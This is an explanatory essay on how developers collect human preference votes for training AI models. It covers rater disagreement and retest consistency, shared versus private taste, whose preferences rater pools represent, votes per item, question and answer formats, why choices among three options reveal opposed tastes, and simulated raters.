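| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
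| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One style of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and underspecified prompts. In one example, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. In another, the prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database). One answer described what such a server does, while the other imitated one by showing a command prompt.

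A vague prompt, as in the PostgreSQL case, is a different problem from an unclear question put to raters. Real users write vague prompts, so raters' different readings may be a useful guide to what users want, and a model could learn to ask users which meaning they intended. If raters disagree about what "helpful" means, the developer has written a poor question and can rewrite it.

These figures are good evidence of what contested answers look like, but weaker evidence of why raters disagree. The "errors" row covers chatbot mistakes that some raters missed or minded less, and there is no row for careless rating. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a researcher can attribute a disagreement to one of these differences when a rater's mistake caused it. Zhang and colleagues also analysed only contested pairs, so the figures don't show how often the same differences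 occur in pairs on which everyone agreed.

Occasional mistakes can produce many contested pairs. Suppose four raters always prefer the same answer, but each mistakenly picks the other 12% of the time. They would split on 40% of pairs, about the same share as in MultiPref. This calculation ignores ties and strength of preference. Mistakes don't explain as easily the pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite answers.

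### Would the same person choose the same way again?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers have spent years improving how they combine votes without checking that the votes express preferences. They draw on survey research, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people have a "non-attitude", meaning they hold no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

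Some raters construct a preference on the spot. Asked to rate a chatbot's neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, someone might find it balanced one day and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues consider such ratings a weak signal and recommend asking more carefully. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, and fix the task or screen raters to deal with measurement artefacts such as confusion about the scale. They would train on genuine preferences, which should stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

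The researchers tested these ideas on PRISM, in which people wrote prompts and scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called the two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

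One PRISM rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The median rates are much less convincing, because many of the pairs weren't equivalent. In PRISM the researchers matched prompts, but a person may reasonably score different answers to the same prompt differently. Of 136 inconsistent pairs they examined further, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. PluriHarms supplied just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four differed in harmfulness. On the other three, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. That 17% is a sizeable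 minority, but one of the three pairs consists of a question about finding weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and a request for detailed steps, which a careful rater might well score differently.

In PRISM, the researchers classified only 44 repeats in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these repeats because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the sample can't show how often people are inconsistent. The labels also depend on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores.

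#### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the effect of removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. The less variable half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They report that in simulated panels of five raters, this filtering flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

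This is a questionable measure of consistency, because a theme can include both mild and severe requests, and a rater who distinguishes them well will have more varied scores. The 18.6% may also be too high. According to the paper's appendix, drawing panels only from the less variable raters flipped 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and drawing them only from the more variable raters flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts, and removing the variable raters would account for only about 11%.

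Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model. Their results show that the choice of raters can change labels, but not that the changed labels are better.

#### Objections to the argument

One objection is that statistical models can already absorb this sort of noise, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a vote with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single noise term doesn't distinguish the two. They add that inconsistent raters were more lenient about harm, so the noise would not cancel out. The first reply is persuasive, but the second depends on the paper's doubtful measure of consistency.

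Collecting many votes averages out random errors, but it doesn't help if a particular wording pushes everyone in the same direction, so averaging alone doesn't show that current methods work well enough. The paper gives some evidence of such a push, with a mean harm score of 79.6 for one reactor request and 64.7 for the other. It has no evidence about how much this matters after training, and the researchers accept that larger studies are needed to find out how common the problem is and what its consequences are.

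Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why raters are inconsistent, because the problem persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and the type of content. They say that even a small set of repeated items is useful, so checking need not be expensive. They also point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still use human judgements, even if human feedback comes to matter less as training relies more on automatically checkable rewards.

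#### A direct retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a cleaner, though small, test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

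A 68% repeat rate is what we would expect if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Four raters with the same favourites and the same level of indecision would split on 59% of pairs. That figure can't be applied to MultiPref, which had different raters and questions, but it shows that ordinary indecision could explain much of the disagreement in a preference dataset. The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on "much better" judgements, which left 291 pairs from 821 judgements. This made the labels more reliable but excluded weak preferences, which may be common in real use.

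Zhang and colleagues had several people judge each pair once, while the retest had individuals judge the same pair twice. Separating differences in taste from indecision requires several raters per pair and repeat judgements from each of them.

### Consistency tests and their blind spots

**Repeated items** are the simplest test. The developer shows a rater the same pair again, with the earlier choice hidden, and checks whether the answer changes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session, so that raters can't just remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

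The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is too few for a precise score. A rater who repeats 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score 60% or 80% on 20 repeats. The group average is much more reliable, so it makes sense to use the test to judge the task before using it to exclude raters.

A rater who gives inconsistent answers may have had no opinion, formed one on the spot or stopped paying attention, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Raters can also be consistent without having understood the question as intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, as will someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either.

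**Reworded items** test whether a judgement depends on superficial features of the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" They warn against comparing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", because that adds a second criterion. Ideally, the same person answers both versions some days apart, because a difference between people may otherwise look like an effect of the wording. This test can't detect when a rater consistently reads the question in an unintended way, and it gives misleading results if the two wordings differ in meaning.

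**Swapping the order** of two outputs reveals raters who favour whichever appears first or on the left. It does not reveal other shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer answer, and it does not show how raters interpret the criterion. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model responses were. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and also saw pairs of identical responses, which should get the top score. They gave that score in all 16 cases in the first round, and were highly consistent with themselves on the repeated pairs. But the correlation between different raters was only 0.445 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.688 for form. Carelessness therefore probably does not explain most of the disagreement about meaning, although raters may have interpreted "similar in meaning" differently.

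Asking a rater about related items can show whether they have a coherent position. A rater who values greenery, for example, should tend to favour it in several squares. A low correlation between such judgements may mean that the rater has no real view or is still forming one, and the test can't distinguish these cases. People whose taste is more complicated than the developer expected can also score unfairly low.

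**Checks on how raters read a criterion** cover the main thing the other tests miss. The developer can interview 10 to 20 raters about what they took a word such as "inviting" to mean. With larger samples, differential item functioning analysis looks for questions that people from different groups answer differently even though they otherwise answer alike. It can show that a question means different things to different groups, but not whether anyone's opinion is stable.

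An easier check is to ask raters at the end what they were judging. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, did this after each person had rated a single characteristic, such as trustworthiness. They excluded 76 people who couldn't identify the characteristic they had rated, but only three who had failed the attention checks. Passing an attention check doesn't guarantee that someone is answering the intended question.

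If a dataset has no repeats, information about the raters' backgrounds may help. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that uses this information to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation methods. However, personal taste unrelated to any recorded background would probably look like noise.

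### Shared taste, private taste and noise

If several people rate the same items twice, a developer can estimate how much of the variation comes from shared taste, private taste and noise. Suppose rater $j$ gives item $i$ a score on occasion $t$:

$$y_{ijt}=m+a_j+s_i+p_{ij}+e_{ijt}$$

- $m$ is the overall average, and $a_j$ is how generous the rater is in general.
- $s_i$ is how much raters as a whole like the item, which represents shared taste.
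- $p_{ij}$ is how much more or less this rater likes the item than the other terms predict. It stays the same on both occasions and represents private taste.
- $e_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. This is the noise, and in pairwise choices it corresponds to a low choice sharpness η.

Write $V_s$, $V_p$ and $V_e$ for the variances of the last three terms. Two different raters have only $s_i$ in common, while one rater's two sets of scores have both $s_i$ and $p_{ij}$ in common. The expected correlations are therefore

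$$r_{\text{between}}=\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_p+V_e},\qquad r_{\text{within}}=\frac{V_s+V_p}{V_s+V_p+V_e}$$

If shared taste accounts for 40% of this variance, private taste for 40% and noise for 20%, the correlation is 0.4 between raters and 0.8 within a rater. One can also calculate the shares from the correlations: shared taste is 0.4, private taste is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and noise is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Without the repeat ratings, a correlation of 0.4 between raters would fit equally well with 60% noise and no private taste.

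Perception researchers often summarise the result with a "beholder index", which is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste, or 0.5 in this example. *Warm, lively, rough?* explains that a second version also counts the rater's general generosity, $a_j$, as private taste. Generosity doesn't affect a pairwise choice, because it raises both scores equally, so the first version is more relevant to preference training.

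Besides taste, the private part, $p_{ij}$, can include a rater's stable mistakes and differences in how raters read the question, such as when one consistently judges beauty and another usefulness. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain that a stable difference between raters counts as error if the task has one shared truth, but may be what the researcher wants to measure if each person has their own truth. They offer a statistical check on which assumption fits a dataset better. The developer still has to decide what the label should mean, because a good fit can't settle that.

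### What perception research has found

Researchers studying beauty used to report that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that they had misinterpreted Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability. In this setting, alpha describes how reliable the *average* rating is, and it rises with the number of raters even if they don't agree much. For $n$ raters with an average correlation of $r$, it is approximately

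$$\alpha=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 47 raters and an average correlation of only 0.2 between them, alpha is 0.92. Similarly, *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* found that when participants rated the beauty of photographs, the average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976, while individual participants correlated with each other at about 0.40. A reward model trained on averages may therefore predict the average very well but predict poorly what a particular person likes.

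In three experiments with different faces and raters, Honekopp found that private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to abstract art. They had 95 women rate 100 paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Half the women gave their own opinion and half predicted what other people would like. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* also collected repeat ratings, including how masculine or feminine and how dominant a face looked. The table converts the three studies' results into shares, leaving out how generously each rater scored overall. The figures from Leder and colleagues are for the women who gave their own opinion.

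| Judgement | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of an unfamiliar face | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Attractiveness of a face | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Dominance of a face | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Liking for an abstract painting | 19% | 55% | 27% |

A single score would capture most of what people perceive about a face's gender, but little of what they like in abstract art. People disagree more about how dominant a face looks than about how attractive it is, but the extra disagreement is mostly noise, so personalising a model of dominance would help less than the low agreement suggests.

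When raters predicted other people's taste instead of giving their own, the beholder index, which measures the private share of taste, fell more for faces (from 0.36 to 0.27) than for abstract paintings (from 0.74 to 0.68). People seem to have a fairly clear idea of which faces others find attractive, but not of which paintings others like.

A larger analysis also covers scenes. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed repeated ratings from Australian twins, using one twin from each pair for this calculation. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the table because they include differences in how generously people rate overall, and because the researchers excluded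 people whose repeat ratings correlated below 0.5. They do support the same ordering, with abstract images above faces.

The result for scenes may not carry over to pictures of streets and squares. Leder and colleagues cite work by Vessel and colleagues in which people agreed less about architecture and artworks than about landscapes and faces. A picture of a public square contains both buildings and greenery, so a developer would have to measure how much raters agree about such pictures.

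Agreement about voices varies similarly. Lavan and Sutherland had people rate 84 short recordings twice. Shared impressions mattered more than private ones for ratings of gender, age and health, and about equally for attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found that people differ greatly in which voices they like, by every measure of agreement used.

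The shares depend on the items as well as the people. If a study includes only faces of similar attractiveness, raters have little to agree about, and private taste looks more important. Leder and colleagues chose a varied set of faces and paintings to avoid this, and Lavan and Sutherland found that both the shared and the private parts shrank when the stimuli were less varied. Preference datasets often compare outputs from the same model, and these may be close in quality. Agreement on those pairs could be much lower than on a varied set of images or voices from a laboratory study, so a developer should repeat a sample of the pairs that the model will train on.

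## Choosing the raters and the questions

Repeat judgements show how firmly raters hold their opinions, but not whether other people share them. If every rater is under 35, no loss function can recover what older people would have chosen. Data collection therefore does more than any later step to determine whose preferences a model learns. The developer has to decide whose judgement the model should reflect, how to recruit those people, how much each person contributes, how many people judge each item, and what to ask.

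### Who counts as "the public"

The target population is chosen first because the other choices depend on it. For a model that draws pictures of one public square, it could be the people who live nearby, everyone who walks through, or the planners who will use the pictures. The Montréal project asked local people. Röttger and colleagues mention a project with a much narrower population, in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them.

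Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, asks whom developers should listen to when they collect public feedback on AI. The paper is about evaluation, but the possible answers apply equally to training data.

The raters could be the technology's users. Their chat logs come from real use but don't show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. Users may also differ from other people affected by the technology. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

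The raters can also be people who take part in a study or poll. Researchers can then control what people see and ask follow-up questions, but the pay affects who signs up. According to Dai, a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and nobody at the workshop Dai organised was sure how to account for that.

The last option is to accept reports from anyone who wants to make one. This could reveal problems that no researcher thought to ask about, though people with strong feelings are probably more likely to come forward.

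### Who the raters have been

InstructGPT's pool of raters was small and unusually well documented. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed, reports that the 40 or so contractors were 53% South-East Asian and 17% American, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It selected them partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers when ranking responses and flagging sensitive content.

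On a subjective task, such a test favours people who share the researchers' taste, but it doesn't seem to have made the contractors more alike. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Much less is public about the raters that developers employ in 2026. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information for GPT-4, and Xu and colleagues note that major developers virtually stopped describing their raters after 2022. A September report by the news site 404 Media, summarised by Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, found that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. OpenAI or its suppliers had dismissed several of them for using AI to do the work, so some of the votes that developers pay humans to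 cast may come from a model.

Researchers have published larger and better-described pools. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They included samples from the UK and the US matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Participants earned £9 an hour and talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose themselves. The researchers encouraged them to include some subjects that were controversial or touched on their values. The pool is still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

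*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset built at Meta. Its 3,603 raters came from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The table compares the two datasets with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness choices.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
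|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons per rater | about 1,470 (average) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Votes linked to a rater | no | yes | yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

*DICES Dataset* (2023) covers a narrower question, whether chatbot conversations are safe. It has many ratings for each conversation, detailed information about the raters, and a separate distribution of votes for each demographic group. A developer can therefore see how combining the groups' votes differently would change a safety verdict.

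### Differences between groups and within them

Raters' backgrounds affect their judgements. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which raters who weren't Black were more likely to call African American English toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to call random social media comments toxic. The size of these differences depends on the material. Across eight countries, people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but agreed that support for mass murder is very harmful.

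In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models changed with the participants' location. For example, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places among those in the US. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people were also unstable.

People from the same group disagree too. In Kirk and colleagues' US sample, participants who saw the most popular model's answer alongside three others chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

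For a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the same five countries as Community Alignment. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between four answers to each. Three answers differed in the values they expressed, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. In every country, the average person was near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction.

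That spread probably overstates how much people's values differ. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two value dimensions the researchers analysed, so each person's score on one dimension is an average of about seven choices. People choosing at random would also score near the middle on average, but their individual scores would vary considerably. Repeat judgements would have shown how much of the spread was stable.

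Kirk and colleagues also simulated having a panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much the wider population liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model the population liked less. Panels of 100 US men generally chose worse for the US population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better than representative panels by the whole population's average rating, but worse for people who weren't white.

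A developer who knows the raters' backgrounds can partly correct an unbalanced pool. Suppose half the target population is under 35 but three quarters of the raters are, as in the InstructGPT pool. If 70% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer image A, the raw vote share for A is 62.5%. Giving each older rater three times the weight of a younger one lowers it to 55%, the correct figure for the population. But with only 40 raters, the weighted estimate depends heavily on ten older people and is about as precise as one from 30 equally weighted raters. Weighting also can't represent a group missing from the pool, or correct for differences of taste unrelated to the recorded backgrounds.

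### How much each person contributes

A few raters can supply much of the data even when the pool is large. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors supplied the training data, but five of them supplied about half of it. If those five contributed equally and so did the other 51, the pool was about as varied as 18 people with equal shares, by the usual survey formula (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares). On a factual task, the main risk is that the five share a blind spot, whereas on a subjective task about half of the preferences the model learned would be theirs.

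The developer can cap the number of comparisons per person or give each person's votes less weight as they make more comparisons. Caps make it harder to learn individual tastes, which requires many judgements from each person. Partly for that reason, Zhang and colleagues collected more judgements per person than PRISM did.

The developer needs pseudonymous rater IDs to calculate these shares and to reweight the pool. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that releasing linked records carries a privacy risk, particularly when people have discussed sensitive subjects, so the developer may prefer to keep the IDs internal.

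### How many votes each item needs

A few votes do not reliably show what a divided population thinks. If the population splits 60–40, most of a panel of five randomly chosen raters will hold the minority view 32% of the time. The table gives this probability for other splits and panel sizes.

| Raters per item | Population splits 55–45 | 60–40 | 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 6% |
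| 25 | 31% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 16% | 2% | almost 0% |

Five votes are usually enough to find the majority label when people largely agree. Contested pairs matter most on a subjective task, and even 25 raters often give the wrong majority label on them. The vote share is also an imprecise estimate of the true split. If the true split is 60–40, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with ten raters and about 10 with 100.

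Röttger and colleagues conclude that it takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, to get a representative picture of opinion on one item. They cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. No developer could afford that many raters per example for a whole training set.

Training on pooled labels doesn't require many votes per pair. A single vote from a random member of the population is an unbiased estimate of the population's vote share, and the network in effect pools the votes on similar pairs. For the same money, a model may therefore learn more from 1,000 pairs with one vote each than from 200 pairs with five. Many votes per pair are still essential for finding out which pairs people disagree about and for testing whether a model's predicted vote shares are accurate.

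A sensible compromise is to spend most of the budget on items with few raters each and the rest on a shared set that many people judge. Community Alignment has such a set, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. Ten raters are still few for any single pair of responses. If the population splits 60–40, a majority of the ten will prefer the less popular response 17% of the time, and they will tie 20% of the time. Averages over the whole set are much more reliable.

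### The rater's own view or a written rule

The next choice is what to ask the raters. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters given detailed written rules agreed with each other much more than raters asked for their personal views.

A short definition doesn't have the same effect. Raters in the control group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with only a definition to guide them. The posts they disagreed on didn't differ systematically from those that divided raters giving personal views. They seem to have relied on their own opinions. Instructions for preference training often contain this sort of definition, so a developer who writes "Choose the more inviting square, meaning one where people would enjoy spending time" will mostly get personal opinions.

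Writing a real rule takes far more work. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Even long guidelines leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement, and somebody has to decide what the rule should be. But outsiders can read a rule and object to it, whereas the taste of 40 contractors is hard to inspect.

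The two approaches also need different quality checks. When raters apply a rule, disagreement means that someone has misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, so the developer should investigate. Disagreement among raters giving their own views may be what the developer wants to record, and removing people for disagreeing with the rest would distort the data.

Real projects fall somewhere between the two. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task, told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM participants no guidance on what counted as a good answer.

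### "Which do you prefer?" or "Which would most people prefer?"

Asking raters to predict other people's choices measures their beliefs about the population rather than the spread of preferences within it. Suppose 60% of people prefer image A and everyone knows it. If 100 people are asked for their own preference, 60 pick A. If they are asked what most people would prefer, all 100 pick A, and the training data contains no record of the minority's preference.

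Predictions can still be useful when the developer has few raters and only needs to know which option the majority prefers. If each rater guesses the majority's preference correctly 80% of the time, a panel of five is wrong only 6% of the time, compared with 32% when they give their own preferences. But the method depends on people knowing each other's tastes. If only 40% of raters guess correctly, the panel will usually be wrong, and adding raters makes an error more likely. Given the results of Leder and colleagues, the method is riskier for abstract paintings than for faces.

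To train a model to reflect a spread of tastes, the right question to ask raters is which response they prefer themselves. A developer who also wants to estimate what other people prefer can ask raters for their own choice first, then for the percentage of people they think would agree, and keep the two answers separate.

### Giving people options that differ

People can express a preference only between the outputs they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model being trained offers two secular replies, neither group can show which kind it prefers.

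Developers usually get the options by sampling one model several times or several different models. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on the survey's everyday requests and found that, in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help.

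To fix this, they asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that put security first rose from 30% to 53%.

The researchers then trained models to favour each kind of value in turn. Models trained on the usual samples, even those drawn from 21 models, beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiments show that varied options make a preference learnable, but not how well training would work with noisier human votes.

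More varied options also change the outputs' Borda scores, so the developer should choose the range of options deliberately and record how the set was made.

### What each answer format records

In forced choice, the simplest format, the rater must pick one of two outputs even if they seem equally good. Suppose 36 people in 100 prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If those 40 choose at random, the expected result is 56–44, which looks like a population split into two nearly equal camps. Offering a "no preference" option lets them be counted separately. Xu and colleagues recommend analysing ties separately from disagreement, since a tie means that one rater sees no difference between the outputs, while disagreement means that raters prefer different outputs.

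Asking raters how strongly they prefer an output records information that a plain vote leaves out. A scale with options such as "slightly better" and "much better" is easy to answer, though two people with equally strong preferences may choose different options.

Ratings record even more detail. In PRISM, participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Kirk and colleagues chose this format because it encourages subjective judgement and captures how strong a preference is, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They accept that a slider takes more thought, produces noisier answers, and makes scores from different people harder to compare.

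The comparison problem is serious if the developer averages raw scores. Suppose Ana uses only the range from 40 to 60, while Ben uses the whole scale from 0 to 100. Ana gives image A 60 and image B 40, and Ben gives them 0 and 100. Image B wins with an average of 70 against 30, although each image has one supporter. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range produces a tie, but it removes any real difference in how much Ana and Ben care. The developer can't determine from the scores alone whether Ben feels strongly or just tends to use more of the scale.

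A developer can also ask about separate criteria, such as whether a square looks beautiful and whether it looks useful. This helps when raters would otherwise interpret "better" differently, but the developer must choose the criteria in advance and later decide how to weigh them. The PRISM survey suggests that people would weigh them very differently. Participants broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86–89 out of 100. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, with answers spread across the scale.

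Such general statements are also an unreliable guide to particular choices. Before using the models, participants said what mattered to them, but this correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlation. A developer should therefore ask raters about actual outputs, and include one overall question so that raters can weigh the different qualities themselves.

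Raters' written explanations can reveal criteria that the developer missed. In Community Alignment, raters explained 44% of their choices. Xu and colleagues recommend mixing feedback formats, since pairwise choices tend to favour assertive answers. They cite work in which reward models trained on several kinds of feedback outperformed those trained on one.

### Why one choice between two options isn't enough

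When each rater compares only one pair, the votes can't reveal whether raters are indifferent or have opposed tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that this is true even with unlimited raters.

They describe each output by a list of features $\psi(x,y)$, such as how green and how colourful an image is, and each person by a list of weights $w$ for how much they like each feature. The person's score for an output is the weighted sum $w^\top\psi(x,y)$, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Now let half the population have weights $w$ and the other half exactly opposite weights, $-w$. Writing $d$ for the difference between the two outputs' features, the vote share for the first output is

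$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w^\top d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-w^\top d)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. The result is 50–50 for every pair and every $w$, including $w=0$, which means complete indifference. Two passionate camps, two lukewarm ones and a population with no opinion therefore all produce the same data.

A third option breaks the deadlock. Take three pictures of a square with no greenery, some greenery and a lot of it, and give them feature values of −1, 0 and 1. One camp likes greenery, with a weight of 2, and an equally large camp dislikes it, with a weight of −2. If each person picks a favourite from all three, in proportion to $e$ raised to their score, the result depends on the population:

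| Population | No greenery | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |

When people are polarised, hardly anyone picks the middle picture as their favourite. If the camps felt less strongly, with weights of 1 and −1, it would get 24%, so the result also depends on how strongly people feel. Any two of the three pictures would still split the vote 50–50 in a direct contest.

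Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from economics, by Fox and colleagues, which guarantees that choices between three or more options can reveal the whole distribution of weights. A single pick per person is enough, without a full ranking. The theorem has conditions:

- There are unlimited people, and their choices follow the assumed formula.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
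- The options vary sufficiently in every feature.
- The options that people see don't depend on their tastes, which random assignment ensures.

Real reward models aren't linear in a few known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave the general case open. The choice data also can't show whether a rater has no opinion or clicks at random, since the rater's weights are zero in this model either way.

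Several two-way choices from the same person can also help. Suppose each person compares two different pairs of pictures, each pair with some greenery in one picture and none in the other. In the polarised population above, 79% of people would choose consistently, picking the greener picture both times or neither time, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. The developer can detect this difference only by keeping rater IDs, because the separate votes still split 50–50. Chidambaram and colleagues show that learning one person's full list of weights from two-way choices requires the number of varied comparisons to grow with the number of features, which soon becomes impractical for a large reward model.

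Their experiment tested the idea with simulated people, who each made one choice between short descriptions of behaviour. Two of the three personality types were exact opposites. The researchers used a version of DPO that sorts people into types and trains a model for each. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third type. Training with the types already known reached 71–77%. Three options therefore helped with the opposite types, as the theory predicted, but with one choice per person, most of the gap to training with known types remained. Part of the gain may also come from the fact that any choice among three options gives more information than a choice between two.

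PRISM and Community Alignment both showed people up to four answers at once. Developers lose much of the benefit if they split each choice into separate pairs for ordinary DPO and leave out the IDs.

### AI simulations of people

Human votes are expensive, so developers have an incentive to let a model predict how particular people would vote. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between real and simulated answers. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads a description of a person and estimates the probability that they prefer the first of two outputs. The developer buys the person's real answer for some comparisons and trains on the estimates for the rest.

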